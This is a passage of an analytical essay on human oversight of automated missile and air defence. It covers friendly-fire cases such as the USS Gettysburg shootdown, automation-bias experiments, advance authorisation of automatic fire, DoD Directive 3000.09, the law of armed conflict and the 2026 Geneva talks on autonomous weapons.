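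Air Force Times reports that the cruiser's screens showed the aircraft as "unknown", not as missiles, and that observers on board thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship's IFF system had been failing on and off for weeks. Link 16, a data network through which aircraft and ships share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over, and nobody had told its members about the IFF fault.

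Other sources of information were also weaker than usual. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. A radar aircraft overhead was having equipment problems.

A broken IFF system is especially dangerous when the crew thinks it works. Suppose a track is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet, and that only 1% of friendly jets fail to answer a working system. A missile never answers, so silence raises the chance of a missile from 50% to 99%. If faults block half of the friendly replies, silence raises it only to 66%, and if the system is completely dead, the chance stays at 50%. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will still treat the silent track as almost certainly a missile.

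The Gettysburg fired two missiles within about a minute. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and both survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser also tracked a third jet but did not fire at it. By then someone had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." A battle watch captain, one of the officers overseeing the fight, did not give the order to hold fire until almost five minutes after the first report.

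Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes investigators' finding that people across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They had failed to give forceful backup, the Navy's term for challenging a colleague's mistake firmly enough to stop it. The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", and the Navy relieved him in January 2025. In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy also blames a lack of joint training and poor cohesion. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group.

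If only lives counted, even a small chance that the target was a missile could have justified the shot. But instead of guessing, the captain could have asked the carrier's staff, who knew that its jets were coming in to land. A learned model that received the same "unknown" label would have had the same trouble, unless its designers had also built in a warning for when the IFF system was broken. Ordinary software could give a crew that warning.

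### The jets over Kuwait and the drone at Tower 22

Three American F-15E fighters were lost over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran. All six aircrew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences and said the cause was under investigation.

At first, missiles fired from the ground seemed to have hit the US F-15s, but unnamed sources cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that a single pilot fired three missiles after radar showed the jets approaching. Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba the day before.

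Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, calls the story of the single pilot uncorroborated. He reports that three Iranian pilots claimed on state television in June that their low-level raid on an American base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. They had an obvious reason to claim credit, and they dated their raid to the second day of the war, while the jets fell on the morning of the third by Kuwaiti time.

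The US military has apparently not published the investigation's result. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still cites only the statement from March, so it is unclear what the pilot's instruments showed or how long he had. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots normally query the other aircraft's IFF and, if there is no friendly answer, go and look at it. He thought an F-15E would be hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. Because all six crew members lived, he guessed that someone had fired small heat-seeking missiles from behind. If he is right, the person who fired made the same mistake three times despite being able to fly closer and look.

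The mistake at Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, was failing to fire at a drone that killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40 in January 2024. Gopalaswamy and Dant count the attack as a failure of discrimination after detection, since the drone arrived while a friendly one was returning. Public accounts leave it unclear whether the crew could see two separate tracks and, if so, for how long. A crew that required certainty before firing would have spared the friendly drone but also let the attacking one through.

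An operator can do nothing about a threat that no sensor detects. According to *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (The Straits Times, 2026), radar never picked up the drone that hit Port Shuaiba. The soldiers there had heard an "all clear" about 20 minutes before it hit.

### Where the mistakes arose

| Case | Machine | People | Link between them |
|---|---|---|---|
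| Vincennes, 1988 | Tracked the airliner correctly | Misread its height and identity | Height hard to follow on the displays |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Classified a jet as a missile | Accepted the label | Communications equipment missing |
| Patriot and the Hornet, 2003 | Showed a missile that did not exist | Gave an order that led to a shot | Automatic mode turned "ready" into "fire" |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF and data network faulty | Did not challenge the identification | New shift unaware of the IFF fault |
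| Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | Apparently a pilot's mistake | Unknown |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Apparently detected the drone | Held fire | Friendly and hostile drones arrived together |

The Vincennes is the only clear case of people misreading a machine that worked. In both Patriot cases, the machine made the first mistake and its operators failed to catch it. On the Gettysburg, the main problem was that the crew didn't know the IFF system was broken. If they had known, they could have allowed for it.

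Time pressure only partly explains these cases. Rogers had 220 seconds, while the ship in the earlier example had 22 seconds between detection and launch. If the Patriot crew had waited a little longer, the Tornado's path would probably have shown that it was not a missile, but they thought they were about to be hit.

The cases can't show how often operators catch mistakes, because armed forces hold inquiries after disasters but rarely publish anything about an operator who checked again and did not fire.

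### Petrov's reasons for doubt

Stanislav Petrov is the best-known exception. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors.

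Petrov later described his decision as partly a gut feeling and said he had thought the odds were about even. But he had good reasons to doubt the warning. He expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with only five made no sense to him. He knew the warning system was new, and as an engineer he understood it well enough to distrust it. Ground radars, which worked independently of the satellites, did not confirm the attack.

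He also had minutes to think, since an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. He had to decide what to report, not whether to fire. If he had passed on the warning as genuine, other officers could still have found the mistake.

Petrov's strongest argument for a false alarm was that a real American attack would involve many more than five missiles. That argument would be less useful to an officer working on Golden Dome's first stage, which is meant to stop a small attack by a rogue nation, because such an attack could consist of five missiles. The officer could still compare two independent sensors, but would have little time to do so if a missile had to be hit within three minutes of launch.

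### How Patriot and Aegis crews work

Hawley studied Patriot crews for the Army after the 2003 shootings. He concluded that the Army had taught them to trust the system too readily, partly because of Patriot's early reputation for success in the 1991 Gulf War. Training was mostly drills with known answers. Crews learned which buttons to press when Patriot presented a target, but had little practice deciding whether the target was real.

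Hawley also objects to the idea that automation lets an army use less skilled operators. Operators who fire by hand practise the task every time, while those who supervise a computer may watch for months without having to intervene, and then have to recognise within a minute that the computer is wrong. Recognising the error takes more expertise than following the computer, and he argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto fully automated", whatever mode the crew chooses.

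In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita of CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. They argue that similar technology led to different habits because the two services organised and trained their crews differently. Patriot crews learned to rely on the machine by default. After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy put more effort into training Aegis crews to make decisions under stress, and it held commanders responsible for knowing what the automation would do.

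CSET published this comparison in November 2024, and the Gettysburg, an Aegis ship, shot down the Super Hornet the next month. One shooting does not refute the comparison, but the investigators found the same weaknesses that Hawley had described on Patriot, including too little joint practice and misplaced trust in equipment. The comparison also depends on the start date. The Navy's wrong shot since 2003 killed nobody, but if the count starts in 1988, the Navy's mistakes killed 290 people and Patriot's killed three. Neither total accounts for the number of harmless aircraft the crews saw.

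American warships faced the 170 Houthi attacks that Cooper counted, in busy waters and often at night, and the only widely known case of one shooting down a friendly aircraft there is the Gettysburg's. This suggests that trained crews usually make the right decision. It does not show how often a person rejected a wrong identification by Aegis, or how often Aegis was correct.

### Experiments on automation bias

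Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Experiments can measure it directly, because the researchers know when the machine is wrong.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Some had a computer aid that was usually right, while others had only their instruments. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while those without it noticed 97%. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students took it about 65% of the time, although their instruments showed it was wrong and they knew the instruments were reliable.

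*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) describes an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, some participants saw a suggestion that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system, and all of them could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more experience were the most likely to accept its suggestions too readily, and this tendency levelled off among the most experienced. People also took more notice of an adviser described as highly competent.

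The participants were ordinary adults, not missile crews, and did not think they were in danger from a missile. But if the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make operators trust it more without making them much better at spotting its mistakes.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues put people under more pressure in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall which label one of them had and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their minds. The robot's opinions were random, but people reversed most of the decisions it disagreed with. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

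The participants did not know that the advice was worthless, and a real classifier would be much better than random. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often a crew would be wrong, but it shows how easily people abandon a correct judgement after seeing the evidence only briefly.

More recent evidence on time pressure comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate how much of a tissue sample consisted of tumour cells. AI advice improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

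Seven per cent is far lower than the rates in the other two studies that measured harmful advice. The pathologists were experts working on a familiar task, which may explain much of the difference, but the tasks and measures also differed. All three more recent experiments let people form their own opinion before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot operator usually sees the machine's label first.

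### When a second look helps

An operator who has to approve or reject 30 tracks in 60 seconds has two seconds for each, which is enough to read a label but not to check it. If software referred only the six most doubtful tracks, the operator would have ten seconds for each. But the Tornado met all of Patriot's criteria, so such software might well not have referred it to the operator.

Human approval also prevents few wrong shots if the reviewer nearly always agrees with the machine. If the machine raises an alarm for 1% of harmless tracks and the reviewer accepts 90% of those false alarms, the error rate falls only to 0.9%. In the earlier example with 100,000 tracks, 100 of them hostile, the classifier raised 999 false alarms and 99 correct ones. The table compares three ways of handling them.

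| Reviewer | Wrong shots | Threats engaged | Share of shots at real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 999 | 99 | 9% |
| Rejects 10% of all alarms | 899 | 89 | 9% |
| Rejects 90% of false alarms and 5% of correct ones | 100 | 94 | 48% |

The reviewer who rejects a tenth of all alarms prevents 100 wrong shots but also lets ten more missiles through. Rejecting every tenth alarm without looking at it would give the same result. Review helps only if the person rejects a larger share of false alarms than of correct ones, which takes time, independent information and practice.

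The time a reviewer needs depends on the check. Ten seconds may be plenty if the reviewer can see at once that a track is on an airline route, but an answer that depends on reaching another ship by radio may take more than two minutes. The crew can gain time by starting to check before the machine has finished, though the missile is still approaching while they check.

Independent information matters because a person who only rereads the machine's label learns nothing new. Petrov had ground radars that did not rely on the satellites. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had mainly their own radar and an IFF query that gave them no information. A second person is not necessarily independent, since everyone on the Gettysburg who thought the IFF system was working could make the same mistake. Carlson was on another ship with his own sensors, so he was in a better position to disagree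 with Rogers than anyone sitting beside Rogers.

Practice includes learning how the machine fails, what its settings do, and how to tell a superior that he is about to shoot down a friendly jet. The Gettysburg's crew and the rest of the group had enough information between them, but too few people spoke up clearly. Adding another operator at the same screen would not have fixed that.

Michael's 90 seconds could allow a useful check under these conditions, but a ship that wants time for a second shot against an 850 m/s missile has only two seconds, which is not enough. Asking for approval then delays the shot and gives even a good operator little chance of finding a mistake.

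### Better training and displays

Hawley's critics could reply that none of these figures is fixed. Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested one remedy in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). They trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults, and during training the computer gave some of them wrong diagnoses. Those people later checked its advice more thoroughly. The training reduced misplaced trust but did not remove it. A Patriot unit could copy this by regularly adding false tracks to its drills, which would address the British inquiry's complaint about training.

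Telling people how reliable the machine is can also help. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands gave 24 people a simulated shooting task with a device that identified friendly soldiers. If a soldier's transponder was not working, the device displayed "unknown", much as the Gettysburg's screens did. The researchers varied the device's reliability and told only half of the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their reliance on it more appropriately. Displaying the current state of the IFF system beside every unknown track would help a crew in the same way and add almost no delay.

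Other designs make people think before they accept advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including one that asked people for their own answer first and one that made them wait to see the machine's. These reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations of its advice did, but people liked them less. Delaying the advice would be a poor choice for a ship with 22 seconds, but it might suit an officer assessing an intercontinental missile.

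The Navy has evidence that better displays can help officers in air defence. After the Vincennes, it began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Researchers built displays that showed a track's history alongside the evidence for and against each possible identity, then tested them with experienced officers in simulated attacks. The officers identified more of the critical contacts early, spent less time asking each other what was happening, and took more defensive action against imminent threats. These results are stronger evidence that the displays reduce missed threats than that they prevent wrong shots.

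The Navy responded to the Gettysburg shooting with both software fixes and training. Navy officials told reporters that similar IFF software problems affected other ships, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, according to TWZ. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives, but it has not published results showing whether crews now catch more mistakes.

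## Whether human judgement can be given in advance

An officer on a warship allows it to fire by itself until dawn at anything faster than 250 m/s, lower than 60 m and inside a sector that airliners don't use. At 3 a.m. it fires, while the officer is asleep. The officer judged the night's threat in advance, but nobody judged that particular track. Whether a system that fires within two seconds can be under human control depends on whether the earlier judgement counts.

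### The case for deciding beforehand

An officer who decides in advance when a missile defence system may fire has more time than anyone will have during an attack at 3 a.m. The officer can read the intelligence on the enemy's missiles, check with the aircraft carrier's crew when its jets will return, and listen to a colleague who objects. The officer can then use that knowledge to limit where, when and at what types of target the system may fire, and is accountable for what happens under the signed order.

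A short time limit removes much of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a friendly aircraft enters the sector and meets the conditions for firing about once every 50 hours. The chance of at least one such visit is 2% in one hour, 15% in eight hours and 97% in a week. Landmines have no time limit. The soldier who buries one chooses the place and the trigger weight, but the mine may still be there after the war, when children walk across the field.

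Gopalaswamy and Dant want people to write Golden Dome's rules in advance. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, the military body that protects civilians. There, a radar detection can set off a public warning in seconds without anyone approving it. The Israelis wrote the rules for these warnings in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches.

This is a good example of rehearsal but a weaker argument for automatic firing, because a false warning costs so much less than a wrong shot. Suppose one false warning in 1,000 causes a fatal accident on the way to a shelter, and a warning of a real rocket saves half a life on average. The threshold formula then gives 0.001 / 0.501, so a warning is worthwhile if the chance of a real rocket is above 0.2%. When a ship with 300 people on board might be firing at an airliner, the threshold was 58%. A rule whose alarms are right one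 time in 50 would be good enough for sirens and disastrous for interceptors. (Even sirens have a limit, since people who hear too many false warnings may stop going to the shelter.)

Golden Dome also has no record of real launches to rehearse against. Gopalaswamy and Dant report that the US Space Force has signed agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies to build prototype orbital interceptors by 2028. In those agreements they found no rule connecting the sensors to the interceptors, no model for rehearsing such a rule, and no test of it. They work in the industry that would do this work, so they have a reason to call for it, but advance judgement on this scale depends on it.

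### What the officer has agreed to

The main objection is that nobody can foresee every situation a rule will apply to. For example, the carrier's jets may come back early and fly low through the sector at 280 m/s, one of them with a broken transponder. The rule may then allow a shot that the officer would have forbidden if asked. A person on watch might notice that something doesn't fit, although past crews often failed to.

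People can also misjudge the effect of their own instructions. The Patriot officer who ordered the launchers to be ready in April 2003 had not meant to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so the order allowed it to fire.

A learned model makes such misunderstandings more likely. Suppose the officer orders the ship to fire at any track that the two-weight model scores above 0.9. That sounds like a demand for near certainty, but it amounts to a set of speed limits that depend on height. If engineers then retrain the model and the weight on speed rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the same order permits different shots:

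| Height of track | Ship fires above this speed, old weights | Ship fires above this speed, new weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 260 m/s | 257 m/s |
| 60 m | 360 m/s | 323 m/s |
| 100 m | 460 m/s | 390 m/s |

A friendly jet flying at 340 m/s at an altitude of 60 m, without an IFF reply, would not have been fired at under the old weights but is under the new ones. The officer has changed nothing. An officer with this table could at least object to the change. Nobody can draw up such a table for a model with millions of weights, so the officer has agreed to a firing rule that nobody can write out.

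One way round this is to set limits on speed, height, place and time, and to ask whether the officer would accept the destruction of everything that might come within them. If so, the model's opacity hardly matters for bystanders, because the model can only choose among targets the officer has already accepted. A base under rocket fire may meet this condition. But if a returning friendly jet might also come within the limits, the officer is relying on the model not to select it, and has judged the model's reputation rather than whether that particular shot should be fired.

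### Who raises the level of automation

As Gopalaswamy and Dant point out, Guetlein's adjustable automation needs someone or something to decide when people should stop approving each shot. A person could plausibly do this, because it takes only one decision. An officer who needs ten seconds to approve each shot would take 50 minutes to approve 300, but could switch the system to automatic mode in ten seconds.

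Even ten seconds may be too long in the boost phase, where the American Physical Society assumes that interceptors must launch almost automatically. The officer would then have to switch the system to automatic mode before any launch, based on intelligence or political tension. A crisis can last for weeks, and other countries would probably keep launching satellites during it. A permission that expired every few hours unless a named officer renewed it would at least keep the system from staying in automatic mode because people had forgotten about it.

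Software could switch the system to automatic mode instead, for example whenever it counts more than 20 missiles. An enemy who learned the number could launch 20 to keep the defenders approving shots by hand, or add a few cheap rockets to trigger automatic mode. A sensor fault that produced 500 false tracks would be worse, because the software would register a huge raid and remove human approval when none of the tracks was real. The count should therefore depend on at least two kinds of sensor that are unlikely to fail together.

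The rules also need a default for doubtful tracks. Gopalaswamy and Dant give the example of a track that looks like a launch but also like debris. The system can fire at it, leave it alone, or refer it to a person who may not answer in time. Whoever writes the rule has to choose between risking a wrong shot and risking a missed threat, without knowing what the track will turn out to be.

### What American policy requires

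The main American text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the latest public update dates from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association, a non-profit in Washington, notes that neither version explains what an appropriate level is.

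The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the 2012 version. Other provisions fit judgement given in advance rather well. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for further instructions. The people who authorise its use or operate it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

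Supervised defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from senior review only when used for local defence, which Phalanx clearly provides. A network of interceptors in orbit protecting a whole country is not local defence, so a version of Golden Dome that could fire by itself would probably need approval from senior officials before development and again before the military fielded it. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three officials who must approve development. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

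The exemption is less clear about crewed aircraft, because the 2023 version covers only "materiel" targets and a crewed jet is materiel that carries a person.

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. No revised text seems to have become public by early December, but the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, as it did with its new targeting doctrine in April.

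Some critics think the requirement for appropriate human judgment has already gone. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the Pentagon's AI memo of January 2026 "apparently removed" it. This claim is probably too strong if applied to the directive itself, since Trump's June order to update the directive implies that it was still in force. But the memo may well indicate which way the revision will go.

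The unpublished targeting doctrine also warns, according to NDTV, that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems" because of its speed. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Phalanx does both in automatic mode, so the assurance can be true only if software that follows written rules does not count as AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a similar problem with the term "autonomous weapons": it has no settled meaning, and people routinely confuse supervised systems with fully autonomous ones.

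### Missiles, aircraft and the law of armed conflict

Autonomous weapons are already subject to the law of armed conflict. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the law's three main requirements for anyone planning an attack. Distinction means attacking only military targets and fighters. Proportionality means not attacking if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Precaution means doing what is feasible to spare civilians.

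An incoming missile raises few difficulties because it is plainly a military object with nobody on board. Proportionality and precaution still apply to the debris, but an officer can make most of those judgements in advance. For example, destroying a warhead that would kill 50 people is clearly proportionate if its wreckage would kill perhaps one. A written rule can compare the predicted impact point with the area where wreckage would fall.

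A crewed aircraft is much harder to deal with in advance. No military gain can make a civilian airliner a lawful target while it remains civilian. In cases of doubt, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires an attacker to presume that an object normally used by civilians is civilian. The United States has not joined the treaty, but the Pentagon's law of war manual has contained a similar presumption since 2023. Neither document gives a percentage, so a lawyer could not just approve firing at 58%.

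The treaty also requires an attacker to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and this duty continues after the officer has set the rule. A system firing by itself can comply only if someone has built in a check for evidence that the target is not military, such as an aircraft's civilian IFF code and its climb, both of which Aegis recorded correctly on the Vincennes. How much checking is feasible depends on the time available. There is time for a radio call when an aircraft is several minutes away, but not when a missile is ten seconds away.

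The law does much less to prevent friendly fire. These three demands hardly address the Patriot shootings of 2003 or the Gettysburg's shots in 2024, because a friendly fighter pilot is not a civilian. Preventing such mistakes is mainly the job of safety rules and rules of engagement.

Shooting at rockets in peacetime raises a different legal problem, because the law of armed conflict applies only once an armed conflict has begun. Before that, a state's right to fire depends on self-defence under the UN Charter. Anyone who writes an automatic firing rule for an interceptor in orbit is therefore also deciding in advance when the country is under attack, which the president would normally decide.

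### Who answers for a wrong shot

The case for judgement in advance depends on the officer being accountable for the result. Military policies require someone to be. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, compares several of these policies. NATO's principles require that "clear human responsibility shall apply", while Britain requires "appropriate human oversight". Trump's memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but the relevant clause is about censorship, surveillance and civil liberties, and does not mention shots fired in error.

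Answering for a wrong shot can mean criminal punishment, loss of command, or government compensation for the victims. Criminal punishment generally requires more than an honest mistake. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner in 1988, Captain Rogers kept his career, and the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, without admitting legal liability. The Navy removed the captain of the Gettysburg from command, although nobody had died. A government can compensate victims whether a person or a machine chose the target, so automatic firing mainly affects the responsibility of individuals.

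Human Rights Watch fears that no individual would properly bear responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does. This is less of a problem when an officer has set limits on the weapon in a written rule beforehand. Investigators can then ask ordinary questions about negligence: whether the officer checked the flight plans, why the permission to fire lasted eight hours instead of one, and whether a careful colleague would have set the same limits.

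It is harder to decide who is responsible for a mistake when the system uses a learned model. The officer can say that the Pentagon had tested and approved the model, the official who approved it can point to a good test record, and the engineers can show that nothing in the training data predicted the mistake. All of them may be telling the truth. The military could reduce the problem by requiring a named official to sign for each new file of weights and list the conditions in which crews may use it. If the officer used the model outside those conditions, the officer would be to blame. If it failed within them, the official would have to explain why testing had missed the fault.

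### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also has rules on mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations.

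The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a treaty, and about 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week.

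The delegates reached a compromise on 21 November. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call for a binding treaty.

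The United States and the Red Cross agree more on what the rules should be than on whether to make them binding. The Red Cross wants limits on targets, duration and area, and US Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons to keep to a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. Both would allow a Phalanx to fire at missiles within limits set by the ship's captain. They could disagree about a weapon that uses a learned model, because the Red Cross would ban any weapon whose effects its users could not sufficiently predict and explain, while the directive lets officials decide how much testing and understanding is enough.

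A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would not bind the countries with some of the most advanced missile defences. If the three accepted a weaker text in 2028, it might still make them explain publicly how they limit automatic fire.

### Why nuclear launch is a separate decision

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so together. Their statement was political, with no treaty or inspections to enforce it, and it did not cover missile defence. Britain, France and the United States had made a broader commitment in 2022 to human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons.

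There are good reasons to treat the decision to fire an interceptor differently from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. An interceptor fired by mistake may destroy a satellite or an aircraft, while a nuclear weapon fired by mistake could destroy a city and start a war. Delay is also much more harmful in missile defence, because an interceptor is useless once the warhead has landed, whereas a country with missiles on submarines can retaliate hours later.

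Nuclear commanders have nevertheless given judgement in advance. In 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised American air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft without asking him first. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system for retaliating if an attack killed the country's leaders. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how Soviet designers considered making it fully automatic but kept a few officers in a deep bunker to make the final decision. The nuclear doctrine that Gopalaswamy and Dant present as a precedent therefore varied, and in some cases leaders delegated a great deal.

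The two decisions overlap in places. Russia's defences around Moscow have long included interceptors with nuclear warheads, and if Russia promised to keep human control of nuclear weapons, the promise would cover them. More often, the decisions overlap because they rely on the same sensors. If a learned model mistakes a research rocket for an attack, it could launch an American interceptor within seconds and send the same false alarm to the president. Months earlier, an officer might reasonably have approved the rule that launched the interceptor. The promise of 2022 would still require people to check the alarm before the president relied on it, and they would need to know that the interceptor's launch was not separate evidence of an attack.
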